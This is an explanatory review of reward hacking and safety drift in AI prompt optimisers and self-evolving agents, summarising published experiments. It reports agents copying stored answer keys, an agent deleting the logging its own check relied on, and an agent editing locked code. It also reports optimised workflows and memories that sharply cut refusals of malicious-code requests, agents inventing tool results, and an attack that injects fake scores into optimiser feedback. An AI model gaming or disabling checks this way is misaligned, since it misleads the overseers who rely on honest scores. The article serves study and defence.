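A prompt counts as hacking if it restricts the form of the response more than the requirements do, to make a pass more likely. For example, TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". Restrictions that follow logically from the requirements are allowed, so if a task forbids the letter "c", the prompt may ban the word "cat". Each prompt's label was the majority of three GPT-4.1 classifications, each based on the prompt and its requirements.

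| Prompts | Flagged as hacking | Passed all 20 test runs | Average length, original = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | – | 1 |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 31% | 75.7% | 2.2 |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% | 4.7 |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% | 14.7 |

GPT-4.1 flagged 19 of the 148 original, unoptimised prompts. It flagged one, a request for startup ideas in English, because the requirements didn't mention a language. Singhal and colleagues therefore trust the differences between methods more than the rates themselves.

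The comparison also can't fully separate hacking from wordiness. GPT-4.1 was told to check every line for extra restrictions, and TextGrad's prompts were about three times as long as PrefPO's, which gave it more to object to. At least 83% of the verdicts for each method were unanimous, which suggests that GPT-4.1 was consistent, but no human checked whether it was right. The team that ran the comparison developed PrefPO.

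It's debatable whether all of this is reward hacking. Someone who asks for at least 50 sentences and gets 65 has what they asked for, and the added rule works as a safety margin. Singhal and colleagues argue that such rules make responses worse in ways the score doesn't reflect. That's plausible, especially when a prompt bans ordinary words for no good reason, but they didn't measure response quality.

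### Faults in the scoring code

In an early version of another of Wahi's loops, deleting a judge's instructions improved its score. The judge rated several qualities of code from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote its prompt to reduce the average error between its ratings and a set of reference ratings. One new prompt replaced the whole rubric with a short placeholder. The judge then wrote prose that contained no ratings, which the scoring code couldn't read, so the code silently recorded a 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop adopted the broken prompt.

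For example, suppose experts rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge rates them 4, 4, 5 and 4. The judge's average error is 1.25. Giving every program a 3 would reduce the average error to 0.5, because every expert rating is within one point of 3.

The optimiser model probably produced the placeholder by accident, not to trick the scoring code. Language models often abbreviate long passages when they rewrite a document, and the placeholder looks like one of those abbreviations. The selection rule then kept the edit because it scored higher. The support desk could have the same problem if its code recorded every missing rating as five stars, because any edit that broke the rating form would then raise the average.

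The report is inconsistent about how the error was found. Its main text attributes the discovery to a human audit alone, but a later table lists the incident among the rejections by automatic checks.

Searches that rewrite programs have found similar gaps. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly edit code, to look for better ways to choose which items to keep in a model's memory within a fixed budget. The evaluator never checked how many items a program kept, and the search found a program that exploited this by discarding nothing. In one run, the same weakness reappeared at round 1,264, this time through an edit to code that was supposed to be locked. OpenEvolve's default prompt hadn't told the optimiser model which parts it could edit, and the software didn't enforce the limit. The researchers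 threw out that program and reported the one from round 1,073.

A user interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) described a stranger case from AlphaEvolve, a similar system, in which the search created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. The study reports that reward hacking was a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments, even though a model checked each experiment for known loopholes before the search began. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports unintentional reward hacking in an AlphaEvolve search for tools that monitor a model's internal activity.

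*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a search picks parents by score, so a single program with an inflated score can dominate the selection. Its descendants inherit the exploit, and the rest of the search is then largely wasted.

### Wrong labels

An optimiser can also do harm when its reference labels are wrong. Wahi's labels came from human contract reviewers, but a bug in the import code marked a clause as a violation only if its record contained a particular piece of text. The code marked all other clauses as acceptable, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation.

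One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law of its jurisdiction required. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed an incorrect label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimiser therefore deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. This made the agent match the labels more often but do its job worse. Wahi doesn't say how many labels were wrong or how much performance fell.

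Wrong answers did little harm in the experiments by Melcer and colleagues, but those prompts mostly gave general advice. A compliance prompt consists largely of specific rules, and a wrong label can count directly against one of them. The import bug also changed labels only from violation to acceptable, so more data from the same source wouldn't have cancelled out the errors.

This is an exploit only in a loose sense, because the optimiser found no trick. In the later framework paper, Wahi calls it a capability regression and reserves "exploitation" for cases like the judge's vocabulary.

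### Answers left within reach

Some of Wahi's task agents could open files on the computer where the tests ran, which also stored results from earlier runs, including the expected answers. The agents found those answers and copied them, scoring 100% on a set of 47 contract cases. When Wahi removed the stored results and the file tools, agents with the same instructions scored 68.1%. On five smaller sets, the agents scored 100% with access to the files and between 35.3% and 88.9% without it.

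There is good evidence that the agents copied the stored text. One recorded in its reasoning that it would output the text exactly. The agents also passed a faulty case among the 47, whose expected answer was that a full stop in a standard opening paragraph was a fatal violation. Honest analysis wouldn't produce that answer.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because isolation removed the agents' tools as well as the answers. In some isolated tests, the agent ran out of time because its prompt still included an instruction to read a file it could no longer open. The score of 68.1% may therefore understate what an agent with working tools could achieve without using the answers.

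The agents did this during ordinary test runs, and no optimiser caused it. In Lumer and colleagues' study, by contrast, GEPA itself wrote the answer key into the prompts. An optimiser could still make such copying permanent by keeping whichever prompt most reliably sends the agent to the files. Wahi's logs include three proposed edits that told the task agent to read files or run commands. Automatic checks rejected all three, and it is unclear from the report whether stored answers were the reason for the edits.

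### Disabling the check

A more direct case comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code. An appendix to *Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an experiment aimed at tool-use hallucination, where a model claims to have used a tool when it hasn't. For example, an agent might report that its tests passed without running them. The researchers scored agents with a function that searched the logs for such claims.

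One descendant agent disobeyed its instructions and removed the logging that the checking function relied on. The check then had nothing to detect, so the agent appeared to have solved the problem. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, so legitimate improvement was possible. The researchers saw more hacking when they didn't hide the scoring functions from the agents.

The search itself caused this exploit. It shows that an instruction gives little protection when the agent can edit what the instruction is meant to protect. The equivalent at the support desk would be telling the optimiser to leave the refund log alone while letting it change the code that writes the log.

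The system's main results don't appear to come from similar tricks. The best agent from the SWE-bench search also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never trained on, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. A trick that worked only on SWE-bench's scoring wouldn't have transferred like that. The hallucination experiment was a preliminary case study, so it shows that this kind of exploit can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

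### Faults with no known exploit

The rest of Wahi's catalogue consists mostly of measurement errors that an optimiser could exploit, although the report doesn't describe one doing so. (The report counts eleven failures in all, but its catalogue has twelve entries.)

| Fault | What happened |
|---|---|
| Leniency | The judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that would eventually run out of memory and crash. A human expert gave it 1. |
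| Wrong priorities | An agent correctly flagged an illegal 36-month contract term. The judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon. |
| Score before reasons | A judge that gave its score first matched the reference on 23 of 54 code directories. When it had to give its reasons first, it matched on 28. |
| Rigid matching | The scoring code failed correct quotations because they left out standard wording. |
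| Fragile format | A new prompt produced correct answers in a list. The scoring script expected another format and crashed, so a good edit could score zero. |

Leniency is probably the most useful of these to an optimiser. In another case, the judge praised code that silently discarded every error, and called it "defensive". If that judge scored a coding agent, the optimiser might well select a prompt that told the agent to hide errors.

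In the last entry, the judge's own prompt was tuned on 15 directories. The judge then matched the human ratings on 80% of those 15, but matched the reference ratings on only 51.9% of all 54 directories. If the 54 include those 15, it matched on about 41% of the others. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, but some of it may come from the change of rater, because senior engineers had rated only 15 of the 54, apparently the same 15, and a model had rated the other 39.

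### How often does this happen?

Nobody knows how often prompt or workflow optimisers find exploits. Wahi's automatic checks recorded 13 rejections or reversals in roughly fifty rounds, but only five of them resemble exploits, and one of those five was copying by the task agents. Of the other eight, six were ordinary edits that lowered the score and two were prompts with too many worked examples. The checks could catch only problems that someone had thought to look for. Wahi also warns against inferring frequencies from the catalogue, because it lists problems that turned up during other work.

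The report also has a single author, who uses the failures to argue for a particular system of safeguards. Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, each result came from one run, and every model belonged to the same family. The report had no control group of optimisers with a sound judge or correct labels, and outsiders can't repeat the work because the systems are internal. Its percentages deserve much less weight than its evidence that these failures occur. That evidence is still good, because several of the failures, such as the broken rubric, involve a mechanism that anyone can follow step by step.

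Collections of anecdotes don't show how often exploits occur either. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) gathered 26 cases of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved. They chose cases that were surprising, and nobody counted the runs where nothing surprising happened.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. An extra word limit in a prompt and a copied answer have different causes and consequences, so an average of the two would mean little. The rate of even a single kind can vary greatly between models. On one test of tool use, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases, while a version of it trained by reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%.

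According to *EvalSafetyGap*, a useful report would state what it counts as one case, whether the system could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, how the researchers decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. Singhal and colleagues explain what they counted and how they decided what was an exploit, but didn't test what happens when the loophole is closed. Wahi closed a loophole by isolating the agents from the stored answers, but ran each test only once.

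## Can optimisation change behaviour that the metric ignores?

Reward hacking depends on a fault in the metric, but an optimiser can also make unwanted changes when the metric is sound, because a metric covers only the tasks and qualities that someone chose to score. Suppose the shop replaces its star ratings with an auditor who grades every conversation perfectly. The replier's original prompt includes the line "If a customer reports an injury, stop and pass the conversation to a person", but none of the old tickets mentions an injury, so a new prompt without that line will earn the same grades as one that keeps it. The difference will appear only when a customer reports an injury, such as an electric shock from a kettle, and the replier writes back about returns instead of passing the conversation to a person.

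Behavioural drift is an unrequested change in what a system does, whether or not the metric records it. Refusals, caution and honesty are especially vulnerable to drift because tests of coding or maths seldom score them.

A hypothetical perfect grader could distinguish this kind of drift from reward hacking by rescoring the runs that guided the search on the quality the metric was meant to measure. If the winning prompt's score falls, the search exploited the metric. If the score stays the same, a better judge wouldn't have prevented the drift, and the shop would instead need to include some tickets about injuries in those runs.

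The injury line can disappear even if removing it does not improve the score. Optimiser models usually rewrite a whole prompt at once, merging and rewording lines. Suppose each accepted rewrite has a 5% chance of dropping or weakening a line that no test covers. The chance that the line survives 20 accepted rewrites is then $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Lines that the tests cover are safer, because a rewrite that damages one will usually score lower and the search will discard it.

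A rule can also stay in the prompt but have less effect. If the optimiser adds forty lines about parcels, including one that tells the replier to settle every complaint in a single message, the replier may give the injury rule less weight. This is harder to spot than a deletion because a reviewer who looks for the rule will still find it.

### A coding workflow that stopped refusing

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that causes unintended harm. They tested agents that change their weights, memory, tools or workflow. Only the self-training experiments changed the weights, and they lowered the models' safety scores.

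To test workflow optimisation, the team ran AFlow for 20 rounds on the programming problems in HumanEval, starting from a single step that writes an answer. The workflows ran on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model. Accuracy on the validation problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. The team then gave the original system and the best workflow 160 requests for malicious code, such as viruses and ransomware, from a benchmark called RedCode-Gen, and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the system carries out.

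| System | Refusal rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original single step | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| Workflow found by AFlow | 5.6% | 83.1% |
| Same workflow with a safety instruction | 13.1% | 77.5% |

The improvement shows no sign of reward hacking, because HumanEval runs the programs and more of them worked. But HumanEval contains no requests for malicious code, so the search had no information about how an edit affected refusals.

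The winning workflow generates three solutions independently, and an ensemble node picks one. Shao and colleagues found that the node could pick a more detailed solution even when it was more dangerous. In one case, it chose a program that contacted an attacker's control server over one that only printed a message. Choosing more complete solutions is probably useful on ordinary programming problems.

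A short calculation shows how much this preference could matter. Suppose each draft refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the ensemble picks any program over a refusal. The system then refuses only when all three drafts do:

$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

This is close to the measured 5.6%. If the ensemble had used majority voting instead, the refusal rate would have been about 30%, so the low rate in this calculation comes mostly from the preference for answers.

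However, 4.8% is the lowest refusal rate this mechanism could produce. The model probably refuses some requests almost every time and others almost never, and the three drafts will often be alike at the low temperature used in the test (0.1). Both would keep the refusal rate closer to its original 36.3%. The ensemble's preference therefore probably can't explain the whole fall, and other changes, such as new wording in the generation step, may have contributed. Shao and colleagues don't report a test that removes only the ensemble.

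Shao and colleagues tried adding an instruction to the ensemble node to avoid unsafe or harmful solutions. The optimised workflow had refused 49 fewer requests than the original, and the instruction restored 12 of those refusals. The node selects from three drafts, so it can't do much when all three are harmful. Shao and colleagues also point out that someone has to find the vulnerable node first, and that it may not exist until the search creates it.

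### Lessons from past success

An agent's memory can have a similar effect. SE-Agent, a coding agent, summarises its past attempts as written strategies. Shao and colleagues ran it with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on 50 bugs from SWE-bench, and the share it fixed rose from 46% to 60%. With the resulting memory in its prompt, its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

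The memory came from repairing ordinary software, so it gave the model many examples of completing a task and presumably none of declining one. Shao and colleagues suggest that agents rely too heavily on past experience without considering whether it applies.

The experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Before evolution, the system prompt was one sentence describing the model as a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards, it also included three statements that the model could learn from earlier successes to "help you complete the current task". That wording could discourage refusals even if the memory were empty. The extra length might also have had an effect. The team didn't test an empty memory or unrelated text of the same length.

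The prompt's wording affected how often the agent refused. When the prompt described the memories as reference material and told the agent to decide independently, the refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, and the agent still fixed 60% of the software faults.

The starting refusal rates also depend on the set-up. Qwen2.5-72B refused 36.3% of the RedCode-Gen requests before workflow optimisation, but 46.3% before memory evolution in a separate experiment. Small differences in the prompt or code could therefore change the rate by ten points. Refusal rates fell much further after optimisation, by 31 points for the workflow and 45 for SE-Agent's memory.

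The evidence about honesty is weaker. The team gave agents 30 tasks that needed a tool and made sure the tool didn't work. Qwen3-Coder-480B invented a result in 22 cases with a memory of past plans and in 19 without it. GPT-4.1 did so in 21 cases with the memory and in 18 without it. A difference of three cases could easily be due to chance.

The experiments on tools found unsafe behaviour, but they do not show that building or importing tools changed how the agents behaved. Agents built a tool for one task and reused it in a second, more sensitive task, and on average 65.5% of the second tasks involved unsafe behaviour. Agents also repackaged software projects that contained hidden malicious code, and even the most cautious model refused only 7.3% of them. Because there was no comparison with agents that built or imported no tools, these figures mostly show that the models wrote and accepted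 insecure code.

### Repeating what earned good ratings

Another memory experiment by Shao and colleagues is closer to reward hacking, because the agents had an explicit score to pursue. The team wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent three successful and three failed experiences, along with the past success rate of each available action. In the customer service cases, the prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. When one customer asked only about the exchange policy, an agent issued a refund because refunds had the highest past success rate.

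The seven models made no unsafe choices without the memory. With it, they chose unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, or 51.4% when the prompt described the memories as reference material. In a run with published counts, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose unsafely in 39 of the 40 cases and GPT-5 in 14. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended deep breathing to a patient with a gunshot wound, while Claude Sonnet 4 told such a patient to call an ambulance even though that advice had low ratings.

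These cases show that a misleading record can override good judgement, but not how often agents would accumulate such a record, because people wrote it for the test. To examine that, the team ran a simulated service desk for 100 rounds and tested the agent on ten questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had received a high rating for refunding an unreasonable request, and then began to associate refunds with high ratings.

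The shop should worry about this result, but it comes from one run with ten test questions. The published instructions for the simulated customer are also odd, because they describe a drone buyer who gives a high score only if the salesperson lies about the drone. If the simulation really used those instructions, its ratings rewarded dishonesty from the start.

### Later tests with better controls

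In 2026, a separate team ran the length control that the SE-Agent experiment lacked. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, collected experience only from harmless tasks, such as using websites, then tested seven models on harmful ones. The agents retrieved the three most relevant experiences at each step. For five models, the team also replaced the experiences with more detailed system instructions of the same length. These are the attack success rates on BrowserART, a set of harmful browser tasks:

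| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone had little effect. On a set of household robot tasks, experience raised the rate by 2.6 to 8.9 points, while longer instructions changed it by at most 3.3 points in either direction. This is good evidence that the content of the experiences matters, and it weakens the idea that safety instructions become less effective merely because a prompt gets longer. Competing instructions could still crowd them out.

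Memory retrieval may add to the problem. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that save well-rated runs and later retrieve those most similar in meaning to the new task. An agent given a harmful request to fill in a web form will therefore tend to retrieve runs in which it filled in forms successfully. Consistent with this, retrieving more runs made GPT-4o less safe, even though each run was harmless.

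Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also read the cases where an agent went from safe to unsafe. Most involved a general procedure, or a step that was harmless in its original setting but dangerous in the new one, such as lighting a fire. In others, the experience helped the agent format its output correctly. The agent had previously failed to carry out the harmful request because of a formatting mistake, so it hadn't become less cautious. These formatting cases accounted for 39% of Claude's changes from safe to unsafe on the household tasks, but only 9% on BrowserART.

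Including examples of refusals in the memory made the agents safer, but it also made them refuse harmless requests. Similarly, if a shop added injury tickets to its tests, the replier might start passing every complaint to a person.

A second study, *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers skill files. It compared 21 combinations of agents and skill-improvement methods with agents whose skills never changed. Half of the learning tasks were malicious. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to send private configuration files to an outside address and save this as the standard procedure. Much later, someone asks for the standard set-up, and the agent sends the files again.

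Updating the skills raised performance on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. In 15 of the 21, the harm also carried over into a new session that contained only harmless requests. In a test on one of the agents, checks on the skills cut the carried-over harm from 21.3% to 4.0% of tasks. The results don't measure how often this harm occurs in ordinary use, because Mao and colleagues built the tasks around patterns that had already produced unsafe skills.

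Mao and colleagues ran every agent on one 2026 model, MiniMax-M2.7. The other two studies used models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have replaced. Stronger models may refuse more consistently whatever their memory contains, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate on BrowserART and still became somewhat less safe.

### The feedback can raise or lower safety

Optimisation doesn't always weaken refusals. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) started from a one-line prompt and ran TextGrad for 50 steps with GPT-4.1 on harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They tested the resulting prompts on 300 other harmful requests and reported the highest attack success rate at any step.

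| Score given to the optimiser | Starting rate | Highest later rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 7% | 5% |
| Correctness | 8% | 27% |
| Harmfulness, presented as helpfulness | 7% | 54% |

With the helpfulness score, even the worst prompt was slightly safer than the original. After the first batch of harmful requests, the optimiser model added instructions to refuse them. The helpfulness scorer was a trained model and probably gave some credit for safe answers. Switching to the correctness score produced prompts that were much less safe, even without any tampering.

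The last row shows a deliberate attack. The optimiser model was still told to increase helpfulness, but an attacker had replaced the scores with ratings of harmfulness. The attack success rate rose by 48 percentage points. This figure comes from the worst of 50 steps, so it overstates the effect of a typical prompt from the run, but a developer who stopped at that step could have deployed that prompt. A similar attack on the optimiser Trace raised the rate by 45 points.

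An attacker doesn't need access to the scorer. Adding fake scores to the text of the requests raised the rate by 23 points, and a defence that marked this text as separate from the real feedback cut the rise to 7 points. At the support desk, a customer could try this by ending a complaint with an official-looking note saying that full refunds earn top marks.

Developers can also optimise for safety directly. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that writes small programs to detect dangerous actions by agents, then reuses and improves them. It beat four existing defences on all three benchmarks with each of four models. But more than 20% of the programs had security flaws when first written, according to an LLM judge, so better detection didn't guarantee secure code. After a separate audit and repairs,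 the share of flawed programs fell, for example from 45% to 8% on programming tasks with DeepSeek.

### Eight cycles on a mental-health chatbot

SAGE, the multi-agent optimiser described earlier, also rewrote the system prompt of Ash, a mental-health support chatbot with real users. The metric was next-day retention, the share of users who return the day after a conversation. Three of the four researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

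In each of eight cycles, SAGE analysed recent conversations and wrote new prompts. One to three of these ran alongside the current prompt for about 48 hours, with each user randomly assigned to a prompt. The prompt with the largest gain became the new standard if it passed the safety checks. Seven cycles ended with a new prompt, and one kept the existing prompt.

Multiplying the seven measured gains together gives a total rise of 29.4%. Zhu and colleagues recognise that this is too high, because each winning prompt was partly lucky. Their correction, which has the same form as the formula for regressional Goodhart, moves every measured gain towards 1.02%, the estimated average for all the prompts they tried. They estimated the standard deviation of the prompts' true effects at 1.88 points. In the last cycle, the measured gain was 6.53% with a standard error of 3.07 points, so the correction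 kept only 27% of its distance from the average and reduced the gain to about 2.5%. The corrected total is a relative increase of 13.2% (95% interval 4.4% to 22.7%), which would raise a retention rate of 30%, for example, to about 34%.

Clinical experts reviewed every new prompt before any user saw it. Automatic checks measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and safety violations, such as unsafe advice about suicide. A prompt that did worse on either measure could not be selected, however well it retained users. Live monitoring could restore the old prompt if the chatbot stopped following its crisis procedures.

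These checks caught at least one clear case of drift. In the fourth cycle, a prompt written to shorten replies had an acceptable effect on retention, but 13.8% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% for the existing prompt. Without measuring sycophancy separately, the optimisation process would have kept the new prompt eligible to win. Retention and honesty don't always conflict, though. The next cycle's winner was a change called "Honest over agreeable", with a measured gain of 5.1%.

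Retention doesn't measure whether users get better. Users may stop returning because they feel better, or return every day because they have become dependent on the chatbot. Zhu and colleagues chose retention because Ash records it automatically, whereas symptoms change slowly and users have to fill in surveys about them. They cite evidence that people who use Ash more also improve more on a standard depression questionnaire. But people might use the app more because they feel better, and the association doesn't show that a prompt that brings more people back also relieves their symptoms.

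The company kept no group of users on the original prompt, because its policy forbids leaving people with a version it believes is worse. It therefore compared each winning prompt only with the one just before it, so a small loss in every cycle could add up without anyone noticing. The recorded safety figures show no sign of this. Violations stayed at or below 0.04% of messages for the winning prompts, and sycophancy stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7%.

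There is no such reassurance about qualities that nobody recorded. Under the final prompt, Ash must never suggest a deeper emotional problem that the user hasn't mentioned. This could make the chatbot less intrusive, and clinicians approved it. But a good therapist sometimes raises a subject that a client is avoiding, and next-day retention can't show whether any users needed Ash to do that.

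## Why are several agents harder to keep on course than one?

Ash has one system prompt, so if a new version makes the chatbot more sycophantic, its developers know which text to change. The support desk has two agents, so a rise in ratings could come from either one or from how they now work together. Two edits can also cause harm in combination even if each is harmless on its own.

### Dividing one score among several agents

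Credit assignment gets harder with every agent added because, as *Multi-Agent Design* notes, the signal becomes sparser. For example, an old ticket may have a star rating but no record of the ideal draft or the ideal verdict.

The simplest approach is to change one agent's prompt at a time, as GEPA did in the deep-research study by Lumer and colleagues. Partway through the first run, one version scored 0.795 on the validation tasks. Rewriting its researcher prompt raised the score to 0.867, and rewriting its orchestrator prompt in a separate branch raised it to 0.874. The run never combined the two new prompts, so it is unknown whether the gains would have added up. When GEPA wrote a different researcher prompt to go with the new orchestrator prompt, the score fell to 0.805, a drop about the size of the ordinary error in a score measured on 24 tasks.

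### A separate reward for each component

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, give each component a score of its own. Their system, also called Optimas, trains a "local reward function" for each component, which reads the component's input and output and estimates how much that output will help the final result. For the shop's replier, the training would go like this:

1. Run the system as far as the replier.
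2. Sample two drafts for the same ticket.
3. Run the rest of the system several times on each draft, and average the final scores.
4. Train the replier's reward function to prefer the draft with the higher average.

(A real customer can't rate two replies to the same message, so the shop would need simulated customers or an LLM judge for step 3.)

The aim is to satisfy an alignment condition. Let $r_k$ be the local reward for component $k$, $x_k$ its input, $y$ and $y'$ two possible outputs, and $R$ the final score. The local reward is aligned if, for every input and every pair of outputs,

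$$r_k(x_k, y) \ge r_k(x_k, y') \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid y] \ge \mathbb{E}[R \mid y']$$

The expected scores depend on the current versions of the components after $k$. A change to the checker can therefore make the replier's local reward wrong, even if the replier hasn't changed. To correct for this, Optimas collects a small batch of new comparisons after each change and updates the reward functions.

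At each step, Optimas picks a component at random and improves it against its local reward. It can search for a better prompt, train a model's weights or choose a different model. It keeps the change only if the final score rises on a small validation set.

Wu and colleagues tested this on five systems, each built for a different benchmark:

| Task | Unoptimised | TextGrad | DSPy | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
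| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 20.9 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 57.0 | 60.3 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.3 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| HotpotQA | 33.8 | 24.9 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Programming | 36.7 | 35.7 | 33.8 | 38.9 |

Optimas was the only method to improve all five systems, and it used about 710 full runs per system, compared with about 800 for each of the other two. The paper reports an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best baseline, but for two of the tasks that figure doesn't use the highest baseline score in the paper's table. With the highest baseline score for every task, the average gain is about 10.6%.

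Local rewards may not account for all of these gains, because Optimas could also change model weights, settings and the choice of model, while TextGrad and DSPy changed only prompts. On the medical questions, a method that only chose models scored 67.9, close to Optimas's 69.1. More direct evidence comes from a test in which the team optimised one component against local rewards of varying accuracy. More accurate rewards generally led to better final scores.

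The reward functions were also much better than a language model at judging intermediate outputs. Given two outputs from the same component, they picked the one with the higher expected final score 78% of the time. GPT-4o, with 20 examples in its prompt, did so 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. Newer models may do better, but this is a reason to doubt an optimiser model's account of which agent caused a bad result.

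Wu and colleagues prove that, under some mathematical conditions, their method converges to a point where changing any single component would not raise the score. A better system may still exist if reaching it requires changing two components at once.

"Globally aligned" in the paper's title means aligned with the metric, even if the metric is flawed. On HotpotQA, the local reward learned to score short outputs higher, which suits that benchmark's F1 score, and the optimised prompt limited output length.

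### Searching for prompts and connections together

*Multi-Agent Design* presents MASS (Multi-Agent System Search), which optimises prompts and workflow in three stages. It first optimises the prompts within small building blocks, such as a pair of agents that debate or an agent that reviews another's answer. Next, it searches for a good arrangement of the blocks, favouring blocks that raised the score. Finally, it optimises all the prompts again, together in the chosen workflow.

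With Gemini 1.5 Pro on eight tasks, the best optimised block scored about 6% higher than a single optimised agent. Searching for an arrangement added about 3%, and the last stage about 2%. That last gain suggests that the best prompts for separate blocks aren't quite the best for the whole system, though some of it could come from the extra round of searching.

In medicine and finance, experts have often validated a workflow, and changing it would mean repeating an expensive review. *MASPOB* (Hong, Zhang et al., 2026) therefore keeps the workflow fixed and searches only for a combination of prompts. Its optimiser trains a predictor on the scores of past combinations, using a graph of which agents receive which outputs. It chooses one agent's prompt at a time, looking for a high predicted score but giving some preference to combinations unlike those it has tried. It then tests the complete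 combination on the real system.

With 50 validation runs per method, MASPOB averaged 80.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 78.9% for MIPRO. When Hong and colleagues replaced MASPOB's graph-based predictor with one that had no information about the connections between agents, the average fell to 78.3%. This is indirect evidence that prompts interact along these connections. On a different model, Qwen3-32B, MASPOB led MIPRO by only 0.2 points.

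Choosing one agent's prompt at a time did almost as well as searching every combination, scoring 0.3 and 0.5 points lower on the two benchmarks tested. But those workflows had only three and two agents, and both searches relied on the same kind of predictor, so neither would find an interaction between prompts that the predictor had missed.

### Two edits that are harmless alone

This example and its figures are invented. The shop's replier looks up each order before it offers anything, then writes a short summary for the checker, such as "bought 12 days ago". The checker ignores the summary and reads the order record instead. About 1% of conversations end in an unauthorised refund, because some order records contain mistakes that neither agent can detect.

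One edit tells the replier to offer a remedy early. The replier now sometimes drafts a refund offer before looking up the order, and bases its summary on what the customer said. In 11% of conversations, the draft offers a refund on something the customer bought more than thirty days ago. The checker finds the actual purchase date in the order record and sends the draft back, so unauthorised refunds stay at 1%.

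Another edit tells the checker to trust the replier's summary. With the original replier, this is reasonable, since every summary comes from the order record. Unauthorised refunds again stay at 1%. With both edits, however, nobody looks up the date before the refund goes out:

| | Checker reads the order record | Checker trusts the summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Replier looks up the order first** | 1% | 1% |
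| **Replier offers a remedy early** | 1% | 12% |

Statisticians measure an interaction as the part of a combined effect that the separate effects don't explain. Here it is

$$12 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 11 \text{ percentage points}$$

which is the whole increase.

Suppose a manager tests each edit against the original system. Both tests show 1%, so she approves both edits. She could catch the problem by testing the second edit with the first already in place, but only if she counts unauthorised refunds, because star ratings would probably rise. Reading the edits wouldn't help much, because months of accurate summaries seem to justify trusting new ones, even though the accurate ones all came from the old replier. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten proposed edits can form 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations in total. Keeping the workflow fixed wouldn't prevent the problem, because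 both edits change only prompts.

Rolling back the last edit can also mislead. Suppose the checker's edit went live second, and the rate returns to 1% when someone notices the refunds and restores the checker's old prompt. That doesn't show that the checker's edit alone was the cause, because if the edits had gone live in the opposite order, rolling back the last one would have pointed to the replier's edit instead. After the checker's prompt is restored, the replier still offers improper refunds in 11% of conversations, with only the checker to stop them, so the next edit that makes the checker less careful could bring the problem back.

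The record of a single bad refund wouldn't settle the question. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes several methods for tracing a failure to an agent or a step. One of them, AgenTracer, learns partly from failed runs that researchers replayed with something changed. Replaying the shop's run with either a correct summary or a proper check would prevent the refund. Both agents contributed, so a method that names only one would give an incomplete answer.

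### Failures between agents

The refund figures are invented, but researchers have documented failures of this general type. The 2025 Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) sorts failures into 14 types. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it covers 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks, and its types fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the work. The same paper argues that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system, because accidents can happen even when every component works as designed.

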